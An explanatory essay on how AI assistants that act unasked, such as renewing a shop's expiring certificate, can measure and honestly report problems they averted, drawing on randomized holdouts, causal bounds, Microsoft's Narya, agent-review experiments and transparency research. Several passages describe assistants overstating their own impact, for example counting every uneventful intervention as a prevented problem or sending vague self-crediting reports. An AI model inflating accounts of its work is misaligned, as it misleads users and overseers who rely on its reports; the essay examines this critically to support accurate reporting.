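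The second experiment, with 571 participants, tested whether asking permission would help. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when the user had requested help from an AI add-on for PowerPoint, 2.93 when the add-on offered help and asked whether to proceed, and 2.84 when it announced that it had taken "the liberty" of drafting the presentation. The last two averages do not differ significantly, so asking first did not measurably reduce self-threat compared with acting unasked. Approval mattered a great deal to participants in Oh and colleagues' study, but there the agent ignored a preference that users had stated, whereas Harari and Amir's users had stated none.

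Neither experiment tested help that prevents harm. The presentation was in no danger, and participants never learned whether the AI's ideas were good. The researchers chose the task partly because people see a presentation as a reflection of their own ability, which may have increased the threat. Few shop owners see their certificates that way. But if the assistant reports that it caught an expiring certificate, the owner also learns that she missed it, which could sting in a way that a silent renewal would not.

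A closer test would tell participants that the AI had corrected a wrong figure in the presentation an hour before the meeting, and would vary whether anyone had asked it to check.

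## How to establish that a problem was averted

Before an assistant can truthfully tell its user that it averted a problem, someone has to check that it did. People usually check a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true, but an assistant that acts on its prediction changes the result. If the action works, nothing goes wrong, whether the prediction was correct or a false alarm.

Hospitals face the same difficulty with prognostic models, programs that estimate a patient's risk of a bad outcome. In a 2019 article, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

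*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to the warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 60 percent risk, and treatment protects 50 of the 60 who were in danger. The hospital's records will show 10 cases where the model predicted 60. They would look the same if only 10 patients had been in danger and the treatment had done nothing. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes will therefore rate the accurate model as badly as one that overestimated the risk, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that doctors may then stop trusting the accurate model.

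*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after doctors start using it and still harm patients. It also shows that a drop in the model's ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones may be a sign that it helps.

The problem gets worse if the model learns from these records. If doctors treat patients because of a model's warnings, and the hospital then retrains the model on those patients, it learns that people with those warning signs usually do fine. In a study reported by HealthDay, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identifies) after one retraining. An assistant that learned from its own history could likewise conclude that expiring certificates rarely cause outages, because it had always renewed them in time.

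### Four ways to estimate what would have happened

To estimate what would have happened without the assistant's help, a company needs cases in which the assistant did not act, and they should resemble the cases in which it did.

The strongest method is a randomized holdout, in which chance decides whether the assistant acts, so the two groups of cases differ on average only in what it did. The company still has to record problems equally well in both groups, and one case must not affect another. If two shops share a server, a repair made for one may also protect the other, which makes the held-out cases look safer than they would be without the assistant.

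A holdout also includes only people who already have the assistant. A shop owner who relies on it may have stopped checking her certificates, so a problem the assistant leaves alone would then be more likely to cause an outage than before she had the assistant. To find out how much better off owners are with the assistant than without it, a company would have to randomize whole shops. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest a similar design for hospitals, a cluster-randomized trial in which some units or hospitals use the model and others don't.

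The next best method is to have the assistant record each problem it expects during a trial period, without acting on any of them. This shows how many of its predictions come true, but not whether acting would have helped. The results also apply after the trial only if conditions stay the same. If a web host fixes its automatic renewals after the trial, for example, the results will overstate the later risk.

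A coding agent can test whether a change to software averted a problem without putting customers at risk. If it changes the shop's checkout program, it can keep the old version and run the day's orders through a copy of it. If the old version crashes, the agent has good evidence that this particular change averted a problem. The test works less well when the result depends on how people would have reacted, rather than just on the code and the recorded orders.

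A weaker method compares the assistant's cases with similar cases it did not handle, such as certificates whose owners declined a renewal. The comparison is valid only if both groups faced the same risk after adjustment for recorded differences. But owners may decline because they know their host will renew the certificate. If problems follow in 10 percent of declined cases and 5 percent of the assistant's, the estimate would be 5 problems prevented per 100 interventions. If 30 percent of the assistant's cases would have gone wrong without it, the true number is 25. Using shops without an assistant as the comparison group could instead overstate the assistant's effect if their owners pay less attention to their servers.

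The assistant's own estimate is the weakest evidence that a problem was averted. It is easy to get for every case, but it is reliable only if the assistant knows how often such problems happen when it doesn't act, which it can't learn from cases where it acted. The coding agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested often changed code that needed no repair, so their confidence would have been a poor guide. A small holdout, a set of cases where the assistant leaves the predicted problem alone, can correct such estimates. If problems that the assistant rates as 90 percent likely happen in only 30 percent of those cases, the company can report the lower figure.

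### What a thousand interventions prevented

Suppose a company runs a randomized holdout and finds that problems follow in 30 percent of the held-out cases and 5 percent of the cases where the assistant acts. Over 1,000 interventions, that means 50 problems instead of about 300, a net reduction of about 250. If the assistant counted every intervention that no problem followed as a success, it would report 950 problems prevented, 3.8 times the net reduction.

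These rates have a margin of error. To estimate the 30 percent to within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the company needs about 320 held-out cases. About 80 of them will become problems that the assistant could have prevented, and the estimate of 250 will still have a range of about 200 to 300.

The 250 is also a net figure, because the assistant may cause some problems as well as avert others. Each case belongs to one of four types, depending on whether the problem would occur with the action and whether it would occur without it. The table shows the two most extreme mixtures of these types that fit the rates.

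| | If the assistant acts | If it does not | Cases if it causes no problems | Cases if it causes as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe anyway** | Nothing goes wrong | Nothing goes wrong | 700 | 650 |
| **Averted** | Nothing goes wrong | Problem | 250 | 300 |
| **Caused** | Problem | Nothing goes wrong | 0 | 50 |
| **Unavoidable** | Problem | Problem | 50 | 0 |

The company can't tell these mixtures apart from the rates, since both give 50 problems with the assistant and 300 without it. For every problem the assistant causes, it must avert one more to keep the net effect at 250:

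averted problems = 250 + caused problems

The assistant can't have caused more than the 50 problems that followed its actions, so it averted between 250 and 300. This means that between 26 and 32 percent of the 950 uneventful interventions averted a problem.

The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formula. They define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a particular event, given that both did happen. Here the event is the assistant's action and the outcome is that nothing goes wrong. Let *p* be the probability that nothing goes wrong when the assistant acts (0.95) and *q* the probability that nothing goes wrong when it doesn't (0.70). If *p* is at least as large as *q*, and the comparison is randomized, then

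(*p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − *q*) / *p*

with the upper limit capped at 1. The lower limit is 0.25/0.95, or 26 percent, and the upper limit is 0.30/0.95, or 32 percent. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow this range using the same data without making further assumptions.

One such assumption, *monotonicity*, makes the lower figure exact. Here it means that the assistant never causes a problem where there would have been none. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention" because they usually apply it to harmful exposures, where it means that the exposure never protects anyone. Under this assumption, the assistant averted problems in exactly 250, or 26 percent, of the uneventful interventions.

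Monotonicity is a risky assumption for certificate renewals, since a botched installation can take down a shop that would otherwise have stayed up. The company can partly check the assumption by examining the 50 failures. If its engineers find that the assistant caused at most 10 of them, the number of averted problems is at most 260, and the range narrows to between 26 and 27 percent.

### From the average to one shop

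An average over many kinds of intervention may mislead a shop owner who wants to know about her own certificate. In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki shows how to narrow the bounds by using other characteristics measured in the same study. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them by using partial knowledge of what causes what.

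For example, suppose that the host's last automatic renewal had failed in 400 of the 1,000 cases. If the assistant does nothing, 66 percent of the certificates in this group cause an outage, compared with 6 percent in the other 600 cases. The overall rate is still 30 percent, and problems follow in 5 percent of both groups when the assistant acts. The probability that an uneventful renewal averted an outage is then between 64 and 69 percent in the first group and between 1 and 6 percent in the second. An owner therefore learns far more from knowing which group her shop was in than from the average.

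The formula also shows when an assistant may say that it "probably" averted a problem. Tian and Pearl note that American courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubled the risk, because the exposure then caused more than half of the cases among exposed people. By the same reasoning, for the assistant to say "probably", things must go well more than twice as often with it as without it. If problems follow in 5 percent of the cases where it acts, they must follow in more than 52.5 percent of similar held-out cases. In the example, the assistant could say "probably" about the first group of shops, but not about the second group or all the shops together.

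These calculations assume that chance decided where the assistant acted, and the answer can be very different when people choose for themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a hypothetical drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who receive it die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't, so the drug seems to account for about one in eight deaths among its users. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose to take the drug. Of those who take it, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who refuse.

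The 28 deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, the same rate as if nobody took the drug. Everyone who would have died without it must therefore be among those who refused, so the drug caused all the deaths among people who chose to take it. Owners who approve some renewals and decline others may also differ in ways that a randomized trial alone would not reveal, so a company could learn more by combining a holdout with its records of owners' choices.

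### When withholding help would be wrong

In the running example, users have 25 problems that the assistant could have prevented for every 100 held-out cases. That may be acceptable for late reminders, but not for payments to a fraudster or the loss of a shop's only copy of its orders. Balcarcel and colleagues note that randomized trials of prognostic models are often unethical, costly or hard to organize, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

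The case for a holdout is strongest when nobody knows whether acting does more good than harm, because the people in the holdout may be no worse off. Once a company knows that an intervention helps, it can hardly justify letting more shops go down to get a more precise figure for its reports. It also has no good reason to hold back when the assistant can see that a shop's certificate expires tonight and the host's renewals are switched off.

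The company can reduce the harm by asking users for consent and excluding any problem that they could not undo. It can randomize only borderline cases, though the result will then apply only to those cases. It can also warn the held-out users instead of telling them nothing, in which case the experiment measures how much better acting is than warning.

### Microsoft's experiments on failing servers

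Microsoft has used randomized comparisons since 2019 to manage failures in its Azure cloud, where customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Narya. It predicts which servers will soon fail and chooses a response, such as moving the virtual machines elsewhere. In some experiments, the choices included doing nothing.

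Microsoft's earlier fixed rules applied the same response to every server predicted to fail, which "prevents us from knowing what would have happened" with another response. Narya instead assigned responses at random. A server flagged twice in one experiment got the same response both times, because the second failure might be a result of the first fault. Narya also counted interruptions from the moment of the decision, so that failures that happened while a slow response was getting started were counted against it.

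Across nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions to virtual machines by an average of 26 percent compared with the old rules. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35 percent. These figures compare one way of acting with another, so they don't show how many interruptions Narya averted compared with doing nothing.

About 79 percent of Narya's predictions were correct, and it predicted about 51 percent of the relevant failures. If Microsoft had successfully dealt with a server that Narya predicted would fail, it counted the prediction as correct when a later diagnosis confirmed the suspected fault. Examining the server afterward recovers some of the evidence that would otherwise be lost by intervening. But a confirmed fault doesn't prove that the server would have failed while customers were still using it.

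Accurately predicting a problem does not establish that acting on the prediction averted it, as one Microsoft experiment shows. Servers that reported a certain disk controller error, and that no other rule had flagged, failed within a week 85 percent of the time. Microsoft expected a large benefit from moving customers off these servers. At first, moving them did not do significantly better than doing nothing, because many servers failed too quickly or had disks too damaged for the move to work. After several months, the experiment showed about 28 percent fewer interruptions. An estimate based only on the failure rate, assuming that every move succeeded, would have greatly overstated the benefit.

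Another experiment showed why a company may need to keep its holdout going. In January 2020, Microsoft began comparing a response to disk timeouts with doing nothing. Doing nothing looked slightly better at first, but by late March the response was consistently better, and the engineers weren't sure what had changed. Microsoft found that reserving 5 to 10 percent of cases for trying the alternatives worked best.

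In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Microsoft describes a successor that began operating in 2024 and further reduced reboots by more than 36 percent. Other causes may have contributed to the drop, so only a comparison with untreated servers could show how many reboots the system averted.

### Randomized tests of AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI agents. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested when it helps to check an agent's work. Their agents handled customer requests in a simulated online shop. Each time an agent was about to use a tool, for example to cancel an order, the researchers decided at random whether a stronger AI model would review the step first. They then recorded whether the agent completed the request correctly.

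This method tests interventions on an agent rather than the agent's unasked actions, but it suits both. Randomizing whether each step is reviewed gives several comparisons per conversation. However, an early review can change what the agent does next and how many later steps there are to review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore separately estimate the effect of one review if later reviews continue at random, its effect if no more follow, and the shop's gain from always reviewing a certain kind of step.

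The benefits of review depended on the step. For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, reviews improved the results when the agent was about to cancel an order or change an item, but the evidence for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing steps that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, though it helped when the agent looked up account details. An assistant that reported a single success rate for all its interventions would hide such differences.

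The researchers used 2,280 randomized conversations to estimate how much GPT-5 nano would gain from each of nine review policies, each covering one kind of step. They then tested each policy directly in 456 further runs. All nine helped, and in eight cases the measured gain fell within the estimated range. This suggests that a company could evaluate several policies with one experiment instead of a separate holdout for each. But the study used small models on standard tests, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the best current assistants.

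### What counts as a good result

Sawarni and colleagues could score each conversation automatically because the simulated shop had a correct final state. Health apps can also measure outcomes. In a trial of HeartSteps, an app for people recovering from heart disease, the app decides at random twice a day whether to suggest physical activity, and a Fitbit records how active the person is (*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, 2026). Such records can also show when a prompt could not have caused the behavior, as in a dental health trial where some prompts arrived after people had already brushed their teeth (*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, 2026).

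Mobile health researchers can randomize their interventions and measure the effect on a *validated outcome*, a measurement shown to reflect what they care about. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of research on when always-on assistants should act without being asked, An finds no such outcome for open-ended assistance, and therefore no shared measure of success for training assistants to intervene at the right time. If an assistant moves a meeting because a train looks likely to be late, the company would still have to decide whether the user was better off, even with a perfect holdout.

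Developers often test assistants on benchmarks with labeled examples. *PRISM* (Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.78 percent fewer false alarms on one such benchmark than strong competing methods. Reducing false alarms helps an assistant interrupt people less, but an assistant can match a benchmark's labels without preventing harm. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from its own survey that accuracy on recorded examples does not by itself predict the benefit in real use. It calls for developers to estimate how much better each intervention is than staying silent, using evidence about what would have happened without the intervention.

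An's objection is strongest for vague goals such as a better working day. Outages, missed deadlines and duplicate payments are easier to count, so a company could start by using holdouts to measure those. It would still have to subtract the burden of interrupting people and fixing the assistant's mistakes. An proposes to include both explicitly in a new benchmark.

### Google's Big Sleep

A single case can provide strong evidence without a holdout when somebody found signs of the danger before the assistant acted. In July 2025, Google said its AI agent Big Sleep had discovered a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the flaw was "known only to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited". The company said it had predicted an imminent attack and "cut it off beforehand", and believed this was the first time an AI agent had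 directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

The evidence is unusual because it didn't come only from the agent. Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of the attackers' preparations before Big Sleep found the flaw (The Hacker News, 2025). If Google's account is right, somebody was getting ready to use the flaw, so repairing it is much more likely to have averted some harm than repairing one that nobody else knew about.

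People outside Google can't check its claim that it foiled an attack, however. Google didn't name the attackers, and SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that the company refused to give details of how it had foiled them. SQLite's maintainers confirmed the flaw, but they said an attacker could exploit it only by inserting commands into an application's database queries, so many applications may not have been exposed. The attack might also have failed for other reasons, and the attackers may have had another way in. Big Sleep also wasn't acting unasked, since Google built it to look for such flaws.

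The shop's assistant could gather the same kind of evidence on a smaller scale. Before renewing the certificate, it could save the old expiry date, the host's renewal settings and the error message from the last failed attempt.

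## Whether reporting averted problems restores credit

The assistant can send the shop owner the saved expiry date and the host's error message in the morning. She might well give it credit, since voters told researchers that they value prevention when they know about it. The closest research on such reports concerns *operational transparency*, which means showing people the normally hidden work done for them. Customers and citizens usually reward this openness, but in an experiment where an AI visibly caught a human adviser's mistake, the AI gained no measurable trust.

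### Showing people hidden work

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with imitation travel and dating websites. In the first, 266 people searched for the same trip. While they waited, some saw only a progress bar. Others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding. Everyone then got an identical list of flights. People who had watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar.

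In the second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one that gave results at once and one that made them wait. Even after a 60-second wait, 63 percent preferred the slow site when it showed its search, compared with 23 percent when it showed only a progress bar.

The third experiment included something more like a written report. Before a 30-second wait, some participants saw a list of 100 sites that the service was preparing to search. They valued the service at 4.49, compared with 3.82 among people who saw only the progress bar and 5.13 among those who watched the search. Yet they thought the service had searched about 53 sites on average, while those who watched thought it had searched 28. Buell and Norton conclude that people respond less to the amount of work than to the effort they feel a service is making for them, which makes them grateful. The comparison is loose because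 the list came before the work and an assistant's report comes afterward. Still, an owner who reads about a renewal afterward may be less grateful than one who watched it happen.

In the fourth experiment, the site took 30 seconds to search either 3 or 36 other sites. Showing the search raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, and the number of sites searched made no significant difference. The gain was about 0.7 points with 36 sites and 0.2 with 3, but 116 participants were too few to tell whether those gains really differed. If they don't, an assistant could earn about as much credit by displaying trivial work as by displaying useful work.

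The last experiment used a dating site, where 280 people received a supposedly ideal match with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. When the photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site search for 15 seconds rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.23 among those who had seen a progress bar, so visible effort made a bad result look worse. With average photos, watching seemed to help a little, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. A shop that is online as usual is perhaps more like an average match than an attractive one, so reporting the work that kept it online may not impress the owner much.

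For *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) tried the idea in a university dining hall. One tablet in the kitchen and another where customers ordered let chefs and customers see each other on silent video. Customers were 17.3 percent more satisfied with the food than when neither side could see the other. In the published version, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017), the increase in reported quality is 22.2 percent.

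Much of that increase seems to have come from better cooking. When only the chefs could see the customers, satisfaction rose by 10 percent, although the customers' view had not changed. When only the customers could see the chefs, satisfaction did not rise significantly. In a smaller test, 48 people ate sandwiches that the staff had made in advance. Those who had first stood in line and watched the sandwich station valued the service more but did not like the sandwich more. A certificate works equally well whether or not the owner watches the renewal, so the dining hall's 17.3 percent increase is a poor guide to how much credit a report would earn.

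Boston is a closer comparison because its residents received messages about finished repairs. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021) studied the city's app for reporting potholes, graffiti and similar problems in *Surfacing the Submerged State*. At first, residents received only a written notice when the city had dealt with a request. From September 2014, city workers could add a photo of the repair or the crew. Users who received photos submitted 60 percent more requests over the next 13 months than users who did not, and the increase lasted for 11 months.

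However, the photos were not assigned at random. A resident received one only if the team that closed the request happened to post it, according to an earlier draft, Buell, Porter and Norton (2017). Someone who starts reporting more potholes also has more chances to receive a photo. The researchers compared each resident's reporting with the same person's reporting at other times. This removes lasting differences between residents, but it can't fully rule out that a burst of interest led to both the extra requests and the first photo.

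A second Boston study did use random assignment. The researchers showed each of 125 people one of three versions of a website about service requests. The first gave only the number of requests in each category, such as those the city had closed the day before. The second also marked recently opened and closed requests on a map, and visitors could click on each one to see its photo, address and description. People who saw this map became 14 percent more trusting of the city and 12 percent more supportive. The third version added the city's large backlog of unfinished requests, and people who saw it trusted the city no more than those who saw only the numbers.

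If users of an assistant respond in the same way, a monthly message that it fixed forty problems will earn less credit than a list describing each one. An honest list would also include problems the assistant missed or failed to fix, and these could cancel the gain. In Boston, at least, showing the backlog did not reduce trust below what bare numbers would have produced.

Trust may also be easier to raise than willingness to pay. In another of the draft's studies, 554 people watched either a five-minute animation of a town government building roads, fighting fires and cleaning up pollution, or a video game clip of the same length. The animation raised trust in government and support for higher taxes, but it did not significantly change how much of a possible $100 prize people offered to give up in tax.

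These studies all concern completed work, which is easier to show than averted harm. A resident who reports a pothole knows it exists, has asked for the repair, and can see in the photo that it is gone. The shop owner never saw a problem and asked for nothing. A report can show her that the assistant acted and help her credit it instead of her web host, but she cannot tell from seeing the work whether the certificate would otherwise have expired.

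### An AI that caught a mistake and gained no trust

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied a case in which people could see the problem as well as the correction. They asked 157 people to play students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student chose a course that made the schedule invalid and the adviser did not notice at first. The researchers also varied who found the mistake:

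- the adviser, by looking in a rule book
- an AI assistant that the adviser asked to check the schedule
- an AI assistant that checked automatically and flagged the invalid course.

Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The paper calls automatic checking "reactive" and checking at the adviser's request "proactive", roughly the reverse of how these words are used in writing about AI assistants. The automatic checker resembles the shop's assistant.

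The mistake lowered trust in the adviser. Without an AI, trust averaged 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser asked an AI to check, the averages were 83 and 67. But participants did not rate the AI significantly differently when it caught a mistake than when there was none to catch. On two of the three questions about the adviser and the AI as a team, they gave significantly lower ratings after a mistake, even though the team had corrected it.

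The AI's work may have helped the adviser more than the AI. After a mistake, willingness to use the adviser again was 1.97 points lower on a seven-point scale without an AI, 1.21 points lower when the adviser asked for the check, and 0.61 points lower when the AI checked automatically. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Kim and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. For the ratings from participants who saw an AI, Bayes factors of 3.7 to 6.7 favored no difference between automatic and requested checking, and Bayes factors of 3.6 to 14.5 favored the mistake having the same effect under both. This is moderate evidence that it made little difference who started the check. It doesn't show that catching a mistake leaves trust in the AI unchanged.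 On that question, the paper has only tests that found no significant effect, and these could have missed a modest one. Only 109 participants saw an AI, which gave the researchers about a 73 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between the mistake and the kind of checking.

Participants may also have learned little about the AI. Each saw one interaction, and the AI was always right. It gave no reasons and didn't indicate how confident it was. If people already assume that software can check courses against a rule book, they would expect a mediocre AI to do it almost as reliably as an excellent one, so seeing it done once should hardly change their trust. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that participants may have seen the correction as a routine procedure that required no judgment. An owner might think the same about reading an expiry date.

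The shop's case differs because no adviser stands between the owner and the assistant. Either the web host or the owner herself missed the certificate. If she blames the host, the report may lower her trust in the host more than it raises her trust in the assistant. The experiment also measured trust, not gratitude, and someone can be grateful for a correction without thinking any better of the AI.

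### Displays of protection in security software

Users don't notice encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading their data, when it works, so researchers have tested whether apps should draw attention to it. In *Security – Visible, Yet Unseen?* (2019), Distler, Zollinger and colleagues gave 38 people one of two versions of an electronic voting app. Those whose version displayed its security mechanisms had a better overall experience.

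Larger studies suggest that this depends on the kind of display. *Complex but in a good way* tested descriptions and pictures of encryption in online banking and voting on 2,180 people. The descriptions, especially more complex ones, made people feel more secure and helped them understand what encryption does. The pictures had no significant effect. *On the Limited Impact of Visualizing Encryption* (Stransky, Wermke and colleagues, 2021) found that a messaging app needed only a plain statement that messages are encrypted. Icons made people's impressions worse, and animations had no significant effect on how secure or trustworthy people thought the messages were.

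Pictures helped in Boston, probably because a photo of a filled pothole is evidence that somebody filled it. A padlock icon is weaker evidence, because any app can display one. A renewed certificate can't be photographed like a pothole, but a line of text giving its old and new expiry dates can serve the same purpose.

Readers of a technical description can rarely tell whether it is true. If complex text makes people feel safer, a report full of error codes could win an owner's confidence even if the assistant had misread the log. Stransky and colleagues also found that people's impressions depended more on their expectations and the app's reputation than on what the app displayed. A well-written report may not change the mind of an owner who already distrusts the company behind her assistant.

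Some browsers and ad blockers keep a running count of the trackers they have blocked. Trackers are code that records what a person does online. The count shows that the program is active, but not how many of those trackers would have harmed the user. A running count of an assistant's interventions would have the same flaw.

### Notices, digests, logs and undo buttons

A report also takes up the user's attention, and a study of help in a computer game gives some idea of how frustrating that can be. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested an AI helper called PEARL on ten people with computer science degrees while they played Parallel, a puzzle game that teaches programming. By default, PEARL offered advice every time a player linked two elements of the puzzle. Players rated their frustration at 56.5 out of 100 with PEARL and 43.2 with a tool that let them look at other players'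 solutions. At least five of the ten minimized PEARL or stopped using it.

Four players objected to the interruptions. One complained that the AI "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Players seldom objected to the advice itself, and several liked advice they had asked for. Another player lost trust in PEARL after reading a message about a piece that was no longer on the board. An assistant's report can also go out of date if the owner changes her server before she reads it.

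The study is small, and the two tools differed in much more than timing, so interruptions may account for only part of the extra frustration. PEARL also gave advice on unfinished work, which is harder to ignore than a report of a finished repair. But an assistant that makes forty repairs a month could still send forty reports.

Companies can choose among several forms of report, and they can combine them.

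| | What the user learns | Interruption | Chance to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate notice** | What the assistant has just done | One for every action | Best, if she is awake and free to act |
| **Daily or weekly digest** | Everything it did, including repeated problems | One per digest | Too late for mistakes that do harm quickly |
| **Log on request** | The full record, if she looks | None | Poor until she notices that something is wrong |
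| **Evidence with an undo button** | Why it acted, and what it found | Depends on whether it comes in a notice, digest or log | Good for as long as the action is reversible |

An immediate notice is worth sending if the damage it prevents outweighs the interruption. Compared with a digest the next morning, the average extra benefit of one notice is

chance of a mistake × chance that she corrects it in time × damage before the digest

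Suppose 2 percent of an assistant's price changes are wrong, each wrong price costs the shop $80 by morning, and immediate notices would lead the owner to correct half of them in time to avoid any loss. Each notice is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $80, or 80 cents. If she would pay more than that to avoid an interruption, notices of price changes should wait for the digest. Notice of a successful renewal late in the evening can wait too, because she won't correct anything while she's asleep. If the renewal fails, something is certainly wrong, and the assistant may be right to wake her.

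A digest suits most uneventful interventions. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study readily accepted help an agent gave overnight, and Claude Duet already sends its users a morning brief. A digest can also reveal a pattern. An owner who sees that the assistant has renewed certificates for four of her sites in a month may realize that the host's automatic renewal is broken and get it fixed. But if every item gets equal space, she may skim past the one that matters. The assistant could list failures first, then actions she can still reverse.

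With only a log, the notice rate will stay close to zero, because she has no reason to open it after a quiet night. A log is more useful when something breaks. Breunig had to work out for himself which settings Claude had changed between his experiments, and a complete log would have shown him. It could also help confirm or rule out suspected sabotage.

If a user can undo the assistant's action before the danger arrives, she can treat the action as a warning and find out what would have happened without it. Suppose the assistant renews the certificate at eight in the evening, and the owner, who believes her host will renew it, restores the old one at nine. By midnight, when the old certificate expires, she will know whether the host renewed it. After that, restoring the old certificate would take the shop offline, so the assistant should remove the undo button. Some actions can never be fully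 undone. The assistant can move a meeting back to its old time, but by then the other people may have made new plans.

The company could treat each action a user undoes as a sign that the user thought it unnecessary. But it should not assume the other actions were necessary, because a user who never reads the reports never undoes anything.

### Two reports of the same renewal

The assistant could send the owner this report:

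> Last night I prevented an outage of your online shop by fixing a security problem that would have turned your customers away. Everything is working normally, and you don't need to do anything.

Or it could send this one:

> At 9:14 last night I renewed your shop website's certificate, which was due to expire at midnight. The new one is valid until March 4. Your web host's automatic renewal had failed on December 1 and 3, and its settings showed no further attempt before midnight. Without the renewal, your shop would probably have gone offline, but I can't rule out that the host's staff would have stepped in. The renewal was free. You can open both certificates and the host's renewal log, or tell me not to renew certificates in the future.

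The first report is shorter and may be true, but the owner can't tell from it what the problem was, when it would have struck, or where to check. The assistant could have sent the same words even if the host had been about to renew the certificate at eleven.

She can check the second report by reading both expiry dates in the certificate files and comparing the failed attempts with the host's own log. If the log shows that the host had scheduled another attempt for eleven, she will know the assistant was wrong about the settings. The link should lead to the host's website, because a copy the assistant made is only as reliable as the assistant. A copy is still worth keeping in case the host deletes old entries.

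The line about the failed renewals is the strongest evidence that the assistant averted a problem. As in the earlier example of a thousand interventions, the host's failure justifies the word "probably". If a holdout gave the same figures as that example, the assistant could add that about two-thirds of similar shops went offline when it did nothing.

The owner will not check every report, and she doesn't need to. If 12 of the assistant's 40 reports in a month contain a false claim and she checks five at random, she has about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If the reports were like the first one, she could read all 40 without finding a false claim.

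The second report is harder to read, and some owners will stop after the first paragraph. They will still learn what the assistant did and when the old certificate would have expired. An owner who doesn't know what a certificate is would need another sentence to explain it.

To find out which report works better, researchers could send both kinds to people running an imaginary shop. In half of the cases, the host's renewal would have failed. In the other half, it would have been due at eleven, and the checkable report would mention this. The researchers would compare how much participants trusted the assistant and whether they let it keep renewing certificates. A good report would raise trust more when the host's renewal would have failed. If a report raised trust equally in both halves, the assistant would be getting credit for needless interventions as well.

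## When a report of averted problems becomes self-promotion

A helper can lose credit for an accurate report if the reader thinks the helper is showing off. In *The Braggart's Dilemma*, Berman, Levine and colleagues (2015) report seven studies of how people judge someone who advertises a good deed.

In the first, 201 Americans imagined running into a colleague named Jeff. Half read that they had watched him give $20 to a food bank, and the others read nothing about a donation. Everyone then saw a Facebook post in which Jeff either announced the donation or said he was going to his favorite restaurant. They rated his altruism from 1 to 7.

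| | Post about the restaurant | Post about the donation |
|---|---|---|
| **Donation not known before** | 4.63 | 5.38 |
| **Donation already known** | 5.72 | 5.24 |

The announcement helped Jeff with people who hadn't known about the donation and hurt him with people who had. When 148 students saw him wear a button about his donation, the results were almost the same. Berman and colleagues think an announcement tells people about the deed but also suggests that the person wanted credit for it. For people who already know about the deed, only that suggestion is new.

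Jeff's existing reputation mattered too. Mentioning volunteer work at a dinner party raised his rating from 4.44 to 4.95 when he was an investment banker, but made no significant difference when he was a social worker. In another study, where all 300 participants had seen him donate, he scored 5.80 if he said nothing about it, 4.95 if he announced it, and 5.51 if he also urged others to donate. The appeal gave people something to do with the information, and it recovered about two-thirds of the loss. *How to Share Prosocial Behavior without Being Considered a Braggart?* proposes another remedy, which is to acknowledge someone else involved, such as the organizer.

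An assistant's report usually resembles the top row of the table, because the shop owner didn't know about the renewal. A monthly highlights list that repeats renewals she has already read about is more like the bottom row. Berman and colleagues also expect that people who keep advertising new good deeds will eventually harm their reputations, though they didn't test this.

All seven studies were about people, and the penalty may not apply to a machine. It didn't apply to every boast by a person. When Jeff posted that he had volunteered at a soup kitchen, people who already knew about it thought him less altruistic for posting, but when he posted that he had finished a 10-kilometer race, people who already knew thought him just as athletic. Wanting attention conflicts with being generous, but not with being a good runner. If the owner sees her assistant as a tool, she isn't judging its generosity,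 and a report of a renewal is evidence that the tool works. She may still doubt the motives of the company that sells it.

Jeff had also made his donation. A report can make an assistant look better than the evidence supports without sounding boastful, so the owner's irritation is a poor test of self-promotion.

### Why claims of prevention are easy to inflate

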